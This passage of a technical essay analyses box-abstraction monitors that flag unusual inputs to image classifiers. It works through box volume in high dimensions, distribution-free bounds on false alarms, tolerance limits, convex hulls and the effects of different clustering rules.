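The dimensions 10, 40 and 320 are widths of fully connected layers in the MNIST network that several box monitors share. At 40 coordinates, lengthening each normal side by 29% multiplies the volume by 29,000.

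A box can grow in volume without becoming looser. If the vectors are uniformly distributed over a region that is itself a box, that region is an exact reference for the bounding box. *The volume of the smallest parallelepiped including m random points* (González-Barrios, 1996) derives the full distribution of the bounding box's volume for this case. In 40 dimensions, a box around 100 vectors covers 45% of the region on average, and one around 1,000 vectors covers 92%. The volume more than doubles, but all of the growth is into parts of the region that the smaller box had missed.

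If coordinates are normally or exponentially distributed, the box has no maximum size, and the volume it gains lies where ordinary inputs are rare. Some of the added volume is still useful, because a wider box accepts more new ordinary inputs.

### Larger samples and wider mixtures

A cluster can grow by taking in more inputs of the same kind or inputs of a different kind. For 500 vectors with 40 independent normal coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, the expected side of the box is 6.07, according to SAS. Adding another 500 vectors of the same kind lengthens the expected side to 6.48 and increases the volume about 14-fold.

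Now suppose the 500 additional vectors come from a second group with the same shape but a mean 10 higher in every coordinate. The box must reach from the bottom of one group to the top of the other, so each side is now about 16.07. The cluster again has 1,000 vectors, but the volume has grown by a factor of 8 × 10¹⁶. If the groups differ in only four of the 40 coordinates, the factor is about 510, still far more than 14.

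The box around both groups also contains combinations that neither group produces. In each coordinate where the groups differ, a vector can be in the low range or the high range. Four such coordinates give 16 combinations and 40 give about a trillion, but the data occupy only two in either case. An unusual input that resembles one group in half of the neurons and the other group in the rest would still fall inside the box.

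When a builder uses fewer clusters, each one holds more vectors and usually covers a wider mix of inputs, so comparing small and large clusters cannot show which of the two loosens the box more unless one is held fixed. Building a box around a random half of a large cluster reduces the number of vectors while keeping the mix roughly the same. For the two groups that are 10 apart in every coordinate, a box around a random half of the 1,000 vectors has sides of about 15.6, only 3% shorter than those of the full box. Most of that length comes from the distance between the groups, so separating them would tighten the box far more than collecting fewer vectors would.

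### Why most of a box is empty

A box can be mostly empty even around a single compact group. If the data fill a ball, the tight box is the cube around it, and the ball's share of the cube is

π^(*d*/2) / (2ᵈ Γ(*d*/2 + 1)),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. A disc fills 78.5% of its enclosing square. In 10 dimensions, the ball fills 0.25% of the cube, and in 20 dimensions about 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The rest of the volume is in the corners. The distance from the centre to a corner is √*d* times the distance to the middle of a face, so in 40 dimensions the corners are 6.3 times as far out as the faces. A point in a corner is high or low in many coordinates at once, but the box accepts it because it checks each value separately.

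Despite the ball comparison, a sphere would not necessarily enclose activation vectors more tightly than a box. Database researchers have studied this question because some search indexes group stored points into boxes and others into spheres. Katayama and Satoh (1997), in *The SR-tree*, found that bounding spheres take up much more volume than bounding rectangles on high-dimensional data. According to NPTEL's *Disk-based Index Structures*, notes from an Indian university course, the spheres nevertheless have shorter diameters. A box can take up less volume because it can be thin in some directions and long in others, while a sphere has the same width in every direction. If a 40-dimensional box has one side of length 1 and 39 sides of length 0.1, its volume is 10⁻³⁹. A sphere around the same data needs a diameter of at least 1, so its volume is more than 10¹⁸ times larger.

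The position of the training vectors within a box is also an unreliable sign that the box is mostly empty. Wu and colleagues warn of "white space" when most of the vectors lie close to the boundaries of their box. This warning makes sense in their two-dimensional drawings, but in 40 dimensions, 98.5% of a cube's volume lies within 5% of a side length from some face. Vectors that fill the cube evenly are therefore nearly all close to a boundary, even though the box fits them perfectly.

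Whether a region counts as empty also depends on what the box is compared with. One option is the convex hull of the vectors, which consists of all their weighted averages. In *Volumes Spanned by Random Points in the Hypercube*, Dyer, Furedi and McDiarmid studied how many randomly chosen corners of a *d*-dimensional cube are needed before their hull fills a substantial part of it. For large *d*, the threshold is about 1.213ᵈ corners, or roughly 10²⁷ at *d* = 320. In the same dimension, 20 random corners are almost certain to include both values of every coordinate, which makes the tight box the entire cube.

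Such a box is extremely loose compared with the hull. But if the corners are equally likely, the next normal input will probably be a corner outside the hull, so accepting it is correct. Looseness therefore has to be measured against everything the underlying kind of data can produce, which a finite sample shows only in part.

### Correlated neurons and ReLU zeros

Neurons in one layer are rarely independent. Berchtold, Keim and Kriegel (1996), in *The X-tree*, cite similar experience with high-dimensional data in databases, where strong correlation and clustering confine the points to part of the space. Correlation changes how much of the box the data occupy, but not the expected length of any side, because each side depends only on the values of its own neuron.

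In the extreme case, all coordinates are equal, so the vectors lie along the diagonal of a cube and fill none of its volume. Data that form an ellipsoid fill a share of their box equal to the share a ball fills of its own box, multiplied by √(det *R*), where det *R* is the determinant of the coordinates' correlation matrix. In two dimensions, with correlation *ρ*, this share is 0.785 × √(1 − *ρ*²), which falls from 78.5% without correlation to 34% at *ρ* = 0.9 and 11% at *ρ* = 0.99. In 40 dimensions, a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of neurons makes the share about 160,000 times smaller than the ball's, which is already tiny.

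ReLU also creates empty space in the box. A neuron's lower bound drops to zero, its minimum after ReLU, as soon as the neuron is inactive in one of the cluster's vectors. If a neuron is inactive for 5% of a class's inputs, the chance that its lower bound is still above zero after 100 vectors is only 0.6%. Once every lower bound is zero, the box contains the all-zero vector and every vector whose activations are all weak, even if each training input activated some of the neurons strongly.

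The box also accepts the opposite combination, an unusual input that activates every neuron moderately. Suppose each of 40 neurons is independently inactive for half of the inputs. The chance that a normal input activates all 40 is about one in a trillion, so every training vector almost certainly has at least one zero coordinate and lies on a face of the box. The interior, where all the neurons are active, then contains no training vectors, but the box still accepts inputs that fall there. A monitor that records patterns of active and inactive neurons, like the one Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka built in 2018, would reject them.

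Some neurons are inactive for every vector in a cluster. Their interval is [0, 0], which is as strict as a bound can be, because any activation at all leads to a rejection. It also makes the volume of the whole box zero, however long the other sides are. Wu and colleagues observed that boxes built after clustering often have sides of length zero, in different coordinates for different clusters, so a direct comparison of their volumes says little. (Their cell-based measure leaves out coordinates in which the box around all the vectors has no length.)

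### From empty volume to missed inputs

Empty volume causes a miss only when an unusual input lands in it. Enlarging a box never lowers its miss rate, but the size of any increase depends on where the unusual inputs fall. If neither of two boxes contains the other, the one with the larger volume may well have the lower miss rate.

Berchtold and colleagues found the same problem in the R*-tree, a database index that stores data points in nested bounding boxes. A search for a point has to open every box that contains it, so overlapping boxes slow the search. One of their measures of overlap is the share of the covered space that lies in more than one box. They point out that this predicts search time only if searches are spread evenly over the space, whereas real searches concentrate in some areas. Their second measure is therefore the share of data points that lie in more than one box. For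 vectors describing the shapes of polygons, this share reached about 80% in four dimensions and approached 100% above six.

They could use the stored data as a stand-in for future searches because people tend to search where the data are. The builder of a monitor has no such substitute, because nobody knows where the activation vectors of unusual inputs will fall.

Volume alone is a poor measure of how much a box loosens, because its growth depends on the scale used for the activations. Suppose the builder replaces every activation *y* by 1 − e^(−*y*) before computing the box. This function is increasing, so the same vectors supply the minimum and maximum of each coordinate. A new vector is inside the new box exactly when it was inside the old one, so the monitor makes the same decisions. But if the original activations are exponentially distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the transformed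 values are uniformly distributed. In 40 dimensions, going from 100 to 1,000 vectors then doubles the volume instead of multiplying it by 2.5 million.

The same increase in volume can also affect misses differently. For normal inputs with 40 independent, normally distributed coordinates, growing the box from 100 to 1,000 vectors multiplies its volume by 29,000. The table shows the share of unusual inputs that the box accepts in three invented cases, with the bounds at their expected positions.

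| How the unusual inputs differ from normal ones | Accepted at *n* = 100 | Accepted at *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate is higher by 8 standard deviations | below 0.001% | below 0.001% |
| Every coordinate varies 1.5 times as much | 2% | 29% |
| Every coordinate varies half as much | above 99.9% | above 99.9% |

The growth matters only in the middle case. The shifted inputs fall outside both boxes. The inputs that vary less were already inside the smaller box, so collecting fewer vectors would not have helped to detect them.

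*DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on which case real unusual inputs resemble. It reports that normal inputs produce higher activations than unusual ones in most coordinates of the penultimate layer. It does not test boxes, but a box with lower bounds of zero cannot reject an input for having weak activations, so raising the upper bounds makes little difference for such inputs. The paper also reports that, in a ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 images and pictures of textures differ more in their channel maximums than in their channel averages. A lower bound on each channel's maximum, one of the summaries that Yahiaoui and colleagues monitor, may therefore be more likely to catch unusual inputs.

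Other unusual inputs may be closer to the middle case. For ResNet-50, *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* finds that the features of unusual inputs resemble the positive half of a Laplace distribution, which has the same tail as an exponential one. Very high values are then more common among unusual inputs than among normal ones with a similar standard deviation. Upper bounds can exclude these values, but each increase in a bound brings some of them inside the box.

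Experiments with tighter boxes have also had mixed results. When Yahiaoui and colleagues divided each class into more clusters with their preferred clustering method, AUROC rose on CIFAR-10 but fell slightly on CIFAR-100 for unusual inputs that resemble normal ones. They attribute the decline to noise in the minimums and maximums of small clusters. AUROC depends on the scores of both normal and unusual inputs, so a tighter box can lower it by excluding more normal inputs, even if it misses no more unusual ones.

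## How many vectors a box needs

A tight box around only a few vectors rejects many normal inputs, because a small sample rarely contains a class's most extreme values. If *n* vectors define a box in *d* dimensions, a new normal input falls outside it with probability at most 2*d*/(*n* + 1). This bound holds however the activations are distributed, so a builder can use it to work out how many vectors are enough.

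### A bound for any distribution

The bound requires only that the new vector and the *n* vectors in the box are exchangeable, meaning that every order of the *n* + 1 vectors is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The proof has four steps:

1. Add the new vector to the other *n* and build the tight box of all *n* + 1.
2. Call a vector critical if removing it would shrink this box. Each of the 2*d* bounds makes at most one vector critical, because if two vectors share the extreme value, removing one leaves the bound where it is. At most 2*d* vectors are therefore critical.
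3. The new vector lies outside the box of the other *n* exactly when it is critical.
4. By exchangeability, all *n* + 1 vectors have the same probability of being critical. These probabilities add up to at most 2*d*, so each is at most 2*d*/(*n* + 1).

For a single coordinate, the bound is 2/(*n* + 1), the chance that the new value is the smallest or the largest of all. The proof makes no assumption about how the coordinates depend on one another.

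MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, so in a layer of 40 neurons, a box around 6,000 vectors rejects at most 1.3% of new normal inputs on average. For a box around 1,000 vectors from the 512-neuron penultimate layer of ResNet-18, the bound is above 100% and is uninformative.

The same bound limits how often a box grows, since a new vector enlarges the box exactly when it falls outside. With 40 coordinates, going from 1,000 to 10,000 vectors enlarges the box at most 184 times on average. The bound falls in proportion to 1/*n* but never reaches zero.

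Exchangeability fails when the vectors come from the network's training images, as they usually do. Training adjusts the weights to these images but not to new ones, so the two sets can produce systematically different vectors even if the images come from the same source. The bound is guaranteed only if the box is built from images not used in training. If the builder also discards misclassified images, the bound applies only to new inputs that the network classifies correctly.

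### Independent neurons, correlation and zeros

If the coordinates are independent and continuous, the acceptance rate has an exact formula. A new value lies within the observed range of one coordinate with probability (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), so the whole box accepts a new normal input with probability

((*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1))ᵈ.

The table shows the result for 512 coordinates. The last column covers the case where every lower bound is zero, as often happens after ReLU. Only the upper bounds can then cause a rejection, so the probability is (*n*/(*n* + 1))ᵈ.

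| Vectors *n* | Accepted, both bounds matter | Accepted, only upper bounds matter |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 13% | 36% |
| 1,000 | 36% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 81% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 95% |
| 20,000 | 95% | 97% |

A box needs about 39 vectors per coordinate to accept 95% of normal inputs, or about 20,000 vectors for 512 coordinates. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, so a plain box for one of its classes would be in the first row of the table.

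Exact zeros halve the number of vectors needed, because no new value can fall below a lower bound of zero. The penultimate layer of ResNet-18 averages ReLU outputs over all positions in the image, so a coordinate is exactly zero only if its channel is inactive at every position. Neurons that are almost always inactive reduce the number further. If a neuron is active for one input in 10,000, then after 1,000 vectors a new input exceeds its upper bound about a tenth as often as for an ordinary neuron.

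Correlation between neurons usually raises acceptance too, because the same few inputs tend to be extreme in many coordinates at once. If the 512 neurons were 64 groups of eight identical copies, the box would accept as many normal inputs as one with *d* = 64, which is 88% at *n* = 1,000 instead of 36%. If the neurons were normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair, I estimate numerically that the box would accept about three quarters.

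A theorem Šidák proved in 1967 supports this for normal distributions. A box of fixed size centred on the mean is at least as likely to contain a vector with correlated coordinates as one with independent coordinates of the same spreads. A tight box only roughly meets these conditions, because its bounds come from the sample and are seldom symmetric about the mean.

For other distributions, the rejection rate can be higher than it is with independent coordinates. Suppose each vector has one large coordinate, positive or negative, and values near zero elsewhere. Hardly any vector then sets two bounds, so the rejection rate comes close to its upper limit of 2*d*/(*n* + 1). This limit is only slightly above the rate for independent coordinates when *n* is large. With 512 coordinates and 10,000 vectors, the two rates are 10.2% and 9.7%.

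### Several boxes

The counting argument extends to *k* boxes if the builder divides the activation space into *k* regions before seeing the vectors. Each region gets the tight box of the vectors that fall in it. Among *n* + 1 vectors, at most 2*d* are critical in each region, so at most 2*dk* are critical in total. A new normal input therefore falls outside its region's box with probability at most

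2*dk*/(*n* + 1),

where *n* is the total number of vectors in all the regions. In the MNIST example with 40 neurons and 6,000 vectors, ten boxes raise the limit from 1.3% to 13.3%.

This limit is an average over all regions, and the rejection rate in a small region can be much higher. If one of the ten regions contains only 50 vectors and its 40 coordinates are independent, its box rejects 80% of the new inputs that fall there. These inputs may be less than 1% of the total, so they hardly change the average.

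The bound also helps explain why Henzinger and colleagues found that the German traffic sign dataset had too few images for their usual settings. Its 39,209 training images cover 43 classes, an average of 912 per class, and the network's last hidden layer has 84 neurons. With one box per class in that layer alone, the bound is already 18%. Dividing each class into two clusters would roughly double it. Their coarser clusters lower the bound by reducing *k*, and their enlarged boxes cover some of the extreme values that the training images missed.

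### Clusters chosen from the same data

In practice, a clustering algorithm computes the regions from the original vectors, so the proof no longer applies. The new vector was not used to compute the clusters, so it is no longer exchangeable with the vectors that were.

The bound can then fail even for one neuron. If 100 values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the builder decides in advance to cut at 0.5, the two resulting intervals miss a new value with probability at most 4/101, or 4.0%. If the builder instead cuts at the widest gap between neighbouring values, the intervals have the smallest possible total length, but they miss a new value 7.1% of the time. The widest gap arose by chance, even though it looks like a border between two groups, so new values are as likely to fall there as in any other stretch of the same length.

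*Multivariate spacings based on data depth* (Li and Liu, 2008) notes that the gaps in a uniform sample are distributed like independent exponential variables divided by their sum. The widest of the 99 gaps between the values therefore has an expected length of (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/99)/101, or 5.1%. The stretches beyond the smallest and largest values add 2.0%, which brings the total to 7.1%.

On uniform data, the k-means algorithm would cut near the middle rather than at the widest gap, so its false-alarm rate would probably exceed the bound by less, if at all. With clusters from the same data, 2*dk*/(*n* + 1) is therefore a rough guide to the false-alarm rate, which may be higher.

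Holding out part of the data can restore the guarantee in two ways. The builder can cluster the rest, fix the resulting regions and compute the boxes from the held-out part. The bound then applies, with *n* counting only the held-out vectors. Alternatively, the builder can use the rest for both clusters and boxes, then run the finished monitor on the held-out inputs and count the rejections. If it rejects 30 of 1,000 normal inputs, the false-alarm rate is about 3%, give or take one percentage point. This estimate is valid for any clustering method, and if the network was not trained on the held-out inputs either, it also avoids the problem with training images. It is no longer valid if the builder uses it to adjust the boxes and then reports the result on the same inputs.

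### From averages to high confidence

The bound 2*d*/(*n* + 1) holds on average over the samples a builder might have drawn, so an unlucky sample can produce a worse box. Statisticians have studied this problem under the name of tolerance limits. A manufacturer, for example, may measure a sample of parts and want limits that it can be confident will contain 95% of all future parts. *The Building Blocks of Classical Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing Procedures* (2025) traces the distribution-free version to Wilks in 1942, its extension to several dimensions to Wald in 1943, and a more general form to Tukey in 1947.

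Wilks used the sorted sample values as limits. The share of the population between the smallest and largest of *n* values varies from sample to sample. Li and Liu explain that, for any continuous distribution, this share follows a beta distribution with parameters *n* − 1 and 2. Its mean is (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), the acceptance rate for one coordinate. With 93 values, the beta distribution also gives 95% confidence that the range contains at least 95% of the population.

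Wald applied the method to one coordinate at a time. He took the smallest and largest values of the first coordinate, set those two vectors aside, found the extremes of the second coordinate among the rest, and so on. The coverage of the resulting box, the share of new vectors that it contains, follows a beta distribution with parameters *n* + 1 − 2*d* and 2*d*, and averages exactly 1 − 2*d*/(*n* + 1). The tight box uses every vector for every coordinate, so it contains Wald's box and its coverage is at least as high.

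*Non-Parametric Tolerance Limits* (Murphy, 1948) contains graphs of the guaranteed coverage at confidence levels of 90%, 95% and 99%, for samples of up to 500 and boxes in up to 50 dimensions. Today a computer can calculate the coverage directly from the beta distribution. For 40 neurons and 6,000 vectors, the tight box accepts at least 98.7% of normal inputs on average, and at least 98.4% with 95% confidence.

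Optimisation theory leads to the same formula by a different route. The scenario approach replaces a requirement that must hold for almost every possible case with one that must hold for *n* randomly drawn cases. Campi and Garatti (2008), in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, studied how often the resulting solution fails in a new case. The tight box fits this framework, since it has the smallest total side length of all boxes that contain the *n* vectors. Its 2*d* bounds are the variables, and each vector adds a constraint. The probability that the box's false-alarm rate exceeds a chosen level *ε* is then at most

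∑ C(*n*, *i*) *ε*ⁱ (1 − *ε*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over *i* from 0 to 2*d* − 1,

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* vectors from *n*. This is the chance of fewer than 2*d* successes in *n* trials that each succeed with probability *ε*, and it equals the corresponding probability for Wald's box.

The scenario approach is more general, because its theorem covers any shape that solves a convex optimisation problem. Campi and Garatti give the example of 1,650 random points in the plane. The strip with the smallest vertical width around the points has three variables and contains at least 99% of the distribution with a confidence of about 1 − 10⁻⁵. The smallest disc around them also has three variables and does at least as well. A tight box has four variables, which lowers the guaranteed confidence slightly, to 1 − 6 × 10⁻⁵. A set of *k* boxes in regions fixed in advance has 2*dk* variables.

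Higher confidence requires few additional vectors. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) notes that the required sample grows only with the logarithm of 1/*β*, where *β* is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. For 512 coordinates and a false-alarm rate of at most 5%, the average bound requires about 20,500 vectors, 95% confidence requires about 21,500, and 99.999% confidence requires about 23,300.

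### Rectangles in learning theory

Learning theorists also used the tight box to study which kinds of concept a program can learn from examples. *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1989) uses the concept of a man of "medium build", defined by a range of weights and a range of heights. The program receives the weights and heights of randomly chosen men, each labelled as medium build or not, and predicts the tight box around the men labelled medium build.

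Their proof places a strip along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, just wide enough that its probability is a quarter of the allowed error *ε*. If every strip contains at least one example, the tight box reaches into all four strips, and the part of the rectangle it misses has probability below *ε*. In *d* dimensions there are 2*d* strips, and (2*d*/*ε*) ln(2*d*/*δ*) examples leave at least one strip empty with probability at most *δ*.

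This sample size is far larger than necessary. For 512 coordinates, an error of 5% and a confidence of 95%, it is about 203,000 vectors, more than nine times the 21,500 from the scenario approach. *Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) later removed the extra logarithm, proving that the error is at most a constant times (*V* + ln(1/*δ*))/*n* for a family of methods that includes the tight box. Here *V* is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the size of the largest set of points from which boxes can pick out every possible subset. According to *PAC Learning with Improvements* (2025), the corresponding sample size is optimal.

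Blumer and colleagues show that *V* = 2*d* for boxes. A box can contain any subset of the centres of a cube's 2*d* faces and exclude the rest, because moving one side inward excludes only the centre on that side. Among any 2*d* + 1 points, at least one is not needed to define the tightest box around them all, so every box that contains the others also contains that point. For the same reason, there are at most 2*d* critical vectors in the exchangeability proof.

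More vectors reduce a monitor's false alarms, but none of these theorems limits its misses. Blumer and colleagues assume that the true concept is a box. The tight box then always lies inside the true one, so the program can err only by rejecting positive examples. Normal activation vectors do not fill a box, so a monitor can also accept unusual inputs.

### Estimating false alarms from the box itself

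The bounds so far assume the worst dependence between neurons. A builder can often get a tighter estimate by counting the critical vectors, which are those whose removal would shrink the box. Each critical vector would fall outside a box built from the others, so if 180 of 1,000 vectors are critical, the estimated false-alarm rate is 18%, however many coordinates the box has. Correlation between neurons and zeros in the activations both reduce the number of critical vectors, so the estimate accounts for them.

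*Compression, Generalization and Learning* (2023) turns the number of critical vectors into an interval for the error rate. These vectors alone determine the result, so the paper treats them as a compressed version of the sample. *Learning by Compression* (2026) also estimates the error rate by dividing the size of the compressed set by *n*, and the user then adds a margin for the chosen confidence level. The count requires no held-out data, but it cannot be used to detect a difference between training images and new ones.

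### Why the convex hull needs far more

The convex hull fits the vectors more closely than a box, but it needs far more of them before it contains new ones, as it does with the random corners of a cube. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) cites a theorem about points drawn uniformly from a ball. In high dimension, the hull of *n* points almost certainly contains a new point if *n* is well above 2^(*d*/2)/*d*, and almost certainly doesn't if *n* is well below. This threshold is about 26,000 points in 40 dimensions and about 2 × 10⁷⁴ in 512. The number of vectors a box needs grows only in proportion to *d*.

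Balestriero and colleagues also ran CIFAR images through a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet and picked 10, 20 or 30 of its 512 feature coordinates at random. They measured how many of the 10,000 test images fell in the hull of the 50,000 training images. The network was not trained on CIFAR, so CIFAR's training and test images should be close to exchangeable. The last column gives the minimum acceptance rate of a single tight box around the 50,000 training vectors, calculated from 2*d*/(*n* + 1).

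| Coordinates | Test images in the hull | Minimum expected in the box |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 92% | 99.96% |
| 20 | 21% | 99.92% |
| 30 | 0% | 99.88% |

*Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise finds that image classification requires significant extrapolation beyond the hull in a feature space of 64 dimensions.

The hull needs fewer points only if the data lie in a flat subspace with few dimensions. When Balestriero and colleagues generated points along a one-dimensional curve that bends through all *d* dimensions, the required sample still grew exponentially with *d*. In such a subspace, fewer points are also enough for the box, because it contains the hull and so accepts every vector the hull accepts.

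A monitor based on the hull would miss fewer unusual inputs than a box. But with 30 of these coordinates, it would reject practically every normal image, because nearly all the new CIFAR images fall inside the box but outside the hull.

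## Splitting the vectors into clusters

A list of boxes is a compromise between a single box, which is mostly empty, and the convex hull, which rejects nearly every new input. Splitting the vectors of a class into clusters removes the empty space between groups, but each box then encloses fewer vectors, which raises the false-alarm rate even when the vectors don't form distinct groups.

### Three rules for the number of boxes

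Henzinger and colleagues let the data determine the number of clusters. Their clustering algorithm, k-means, needs this number *k* in advance. It starts from *k* provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. The inertia of the result is the sum of the squared distances between the vectors and the means of their clusters. The builder begins with one cluster and adds one at a time until

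1 − inertia(*k* + 1) / inertia(*k*) < τ.

A smaller threshold τ produces more clusters. Henzinger and colleagues set τ to 0.07 for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and to 0.3 for the traffic-sign dataset. Wu and colleagues later let τ differ between classes and layers.

This rule can stop too early. Suppose a class consists of 20 tight groups, all equally far from one another. With *k* clusters, the inertia is then proportional to 20 − *k*, so going from one cluster to two lowers it by only 1/19, or 5.3%. With τ = 0.07, the search stops at one cluster, and the builder gets a single box around all 20 groups. With 15 groups, the first drop would be 7.1%, and the search would continue until it had separated them all.

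High dimension has a similar effect. Suppose two groups of equal size are 10 standard deviations apart in one coordinate and alike in the others. Separating them lowers the inertia by 38% with 40 coordinates but by only 4.7% with 512, because most of the inertia then comes from ordinary variation in the other 511 coordinates.

In *BAM*, Wu and colleagues fix the average cluster size instead. They choose a target number ρ of vectors per cluster, which they call the density, and divide *m* vectors into

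*k* = ⌊*m*/ρ⌋

clusters, where the brackets mean rounding down. They cap *k* at 10,000 to keep the monitor fast enough for real-time use, although it never exceeded 8,000 in their experiments. The target is only an average, since k-means can put 20 vectors in one cluster and 500 in another. For a class with fewer than ρ vectors, the formula gives zero clusters, so a builder who uses it also needs a minimum of one.

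Yahiaoui and colleagues set the number of clusters to the square root of the class size *m*, rounded down, so the average cluster also contains about √*m* vectors. They wanted compact clusters, but not too many of them. The table compares this rule with two values of ρ. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and CIFAR-10 has 5,000.

| Vectors in the class | Square root | ρ = 100 | ρ = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
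| 500 | 22 clusters of about 23 | 5 of 100 | 1 of 500 |
| 5,000 | 70 of about 71 | 50 of 100 | 16 of about 313 |
| 50,000 | 223 of about 224 | 500 of 100 | 166 of about 301 |

The last two rules give the same number of clusters whether or not the class contains any groups. The τ rule depends on the data, but it requires a new k-means run for every value of *k*.

Extra boxes also slow the system and use more memory while it runs. The object detector in *BAM* examines 1,000 candidate regions per image. With 7,000 boxes for the class "car", the time per image rose from 85.4 to 94.4 milliseconds. Each box stores two numbers per neuron, so a box around 100 vectors takes 2% of the memory that the vectors would need.

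### Which shapes the algorithms favour

k-means favours round clusters of similar width, because squared distances penalise vectors far from the mean in any direction. The main alternative is hierarchical clustering. It starts with every vector as its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters until *k* remain. Its variants differ in how they measure the distance between two clusters:

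- Single linkage uses the closest pair of vectors, one from each cluster. It can follow a chain of near neighbours, so its clusters are often long and thin.
- Complete linkage uses the farthest pair. It avoids merges that would create a wide cluster, so its clusters tend to be compact.
- Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs and usually produces shapes between the other two.

The six vectors (x, x) with x = 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3, 4.6 and 6.1 illustrate the difference. The gaps between neighboring vectors widen slightly as x increases. The table shows the result of dividing the vectors into two clusters.

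| Method | Clusters | Total area of the boxes |
|---|---|---|
| No split | all six | 37.2 |
| Single linkage | first five, last one | 21.2 |
| Complete or average linkage | first four, last two | 13.1 |
| k-means | first three, last three | 12.3 |

Single linkage separates only the last vector, because every other gap is smaller. The other methods cut nearer the middle, which shortens both sides of the larger box.

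k-means does best here, but it handles outliers badly. Take 1,000 vectors with 40 independent normal coordinates, each with a standard deviation of 1, and add one vector that is 20 standard deviations out in a single coordinate. Giving the outlier its own cluster lowers the inertia by about 440, while cutting the ordinary vectors in half lowers it by about 640. With *k* = 2, k-means therefore halves the ordinary vectors and leaves the outlier in one of the halves, where it sets a bound. Complete linkage isolates the outlier, because ordinary vectors are rarely more than 14 apart and the outlier is about 22 from a typical one. The main box then loses the bound that the outlier had set.

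Complete linkage also limits the length of a box's sides. If no two vectors in a cluster are more than *h* apart, no side of its box can be longer than *h*, because two vectors never differ in any one coordinate by more than the distance between them. This limit is weak in high dimension. In the example with 40 coordinates, typical vectors are about 9 apart, but the sides of the box around all 1,000 ordinary vectors are only 6.5 long.

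None of these methods minimises the size of the boxes. Yahiaoui and colleagues recommend roughly spherical clusters because elongated or tilted ones leave empty space in a box. Tilted clusters do, but a cluster stretched along one neuron's axis fits a box as well as a round one. K-means also depends on the scale of the activations. If one neuron's values are ten times as large as another's, its differences count 100 times as much, although the box test treats both neurons alike.

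The size of the dataset can rule out hierarchical clustering, which in its standard form compares every pair of vectors. The 5,000 vectors of a CIFAR-10 class form 12.5 million pairs. In *BAM*, 7,000 boxes at a density of 100 correspond to 700,000 vectors and about 245 billion pairs. k-means compares each vector only with the *k* means, which requires about 5 billion distances per pass for the same vectors. Hierarchical clustering is fast on the small classes of CIFAR-100, where Yahiaoui and colleagues built the complete monitor in 60 seconds, including 14 seconds for clustering.

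Wu and colleagues consider the best clustering algorithm for monitors an open question.

### What a split achieves without groups

The effect of splitting data that has no groups can be calculated for a simple hypothetical case. The data consists of 1,000 vectors, each with 40 independent, normally distributed coordinates. A cut at the median of one coordinate leaves 500 vectors on each side.

Each new box is half as long as the original along the split dimension, so the two together cover the same length as before, and the cut itself does not reduce the total volume. The other 39 sides each shrink from 6.48 to 6.07 standard deviations, a factor of 0.937, only because 500 vectors contain fewer extreme values than 1,000. Since 0.937³⁹ is about 0.08, the two boxes together have about 8% of the original volume.

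Throwing away half of the data would achieve the same. A single box around a random 500 of the vectors has 7% of the original volume. The error rates match as well:

| Monitor | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| One box, 1,000 vectors | 8% | 29% |
| Two boxes, 500 vectors each | 15% | 17% |
| One box, a random 500 vectors | 15% | 17% |

The misses are counted on invented unusual inputs, whose coordinates all vary 1.5 times as much as those of normal inputs. In this example, clustering makes the monitor stricter but no better at telling normal inputs from unusual ones.

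More cuts make little difference, because each round of halving doubles the number of boxes. Halving all 40 sides would produce 2⁴⁰ boxes, about a trillion. With 1,000 vectors, ten rounds already leave about one vector per box.

### What a split achieves with groups

The calculation is different when the vectors form separate groups, as in the earlier example of two groups of 500 vectors whose means are 10 standard deviations apart in some or all of the coordinates. Using one box for each group can leave out the space between them.

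The builder can remove the effect of cluster size by collecting twice as many vectors, so that each of the two boxes encloses 1,000. The table gives the total volume of the two boxes as a share of the original single box's volume.

| Data | Two boxes, 500 vectors each | Two boxes, 1,000 vectors each |
|---|---|---|
| One group | 0.08 | 1 |
| Two groups, 10 apart in 4 coordinates | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| Two groups, 10 apart in all 40 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

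In all three cases, the single box rejects about 8% of new normal inputs. With two boxes, the rate is about 15% when each is built around 500 vectors and about 8% when each is built around 1,000. At an equal false-alarm rate, splitting one group therefore does not reduce the volume. Splitting two groups that differ in only four coordinates still makes the total volume 19 times smaller, because it excludes the space between the groups, where there are no normal inputs.

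Correlation can make a split worthwhile even if the vectors don't form separate groups. In the extreme case, all vectors lie along the diagonal of a 40-dimensional cube. Cutting the diagonal in the middle gives two boxes with sides half as long, which together have 2 × 2⁻⁴⁰ of the original volume, or about two trillionths.

A more moderate correlation also helps. Suppose the coordinates are normally distributed and share a common component that gives every pair a correlation of 0.5. Splitting the data at the median of this component shortens every side by about 22%, compared with 6% for a random half of the data. The two boxes then have about 0.01% of the original volume. The general limit on false alarms for two regions fixed in advance is 16%, the same as without correlation.

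The τ rule partly distinguishes these cases. For 40 independent normal coordinates, the best split into two clusters lowers the inertia by about 2%, so a threshold of 0.07 leaves the vectors in one cluster. With a correlation of 0.5 between coordinates, the best split lowers it by 33%, so the search continues. The fixed-density and square-root rules split both datasets equally finely.

### More clusters on CIFAR

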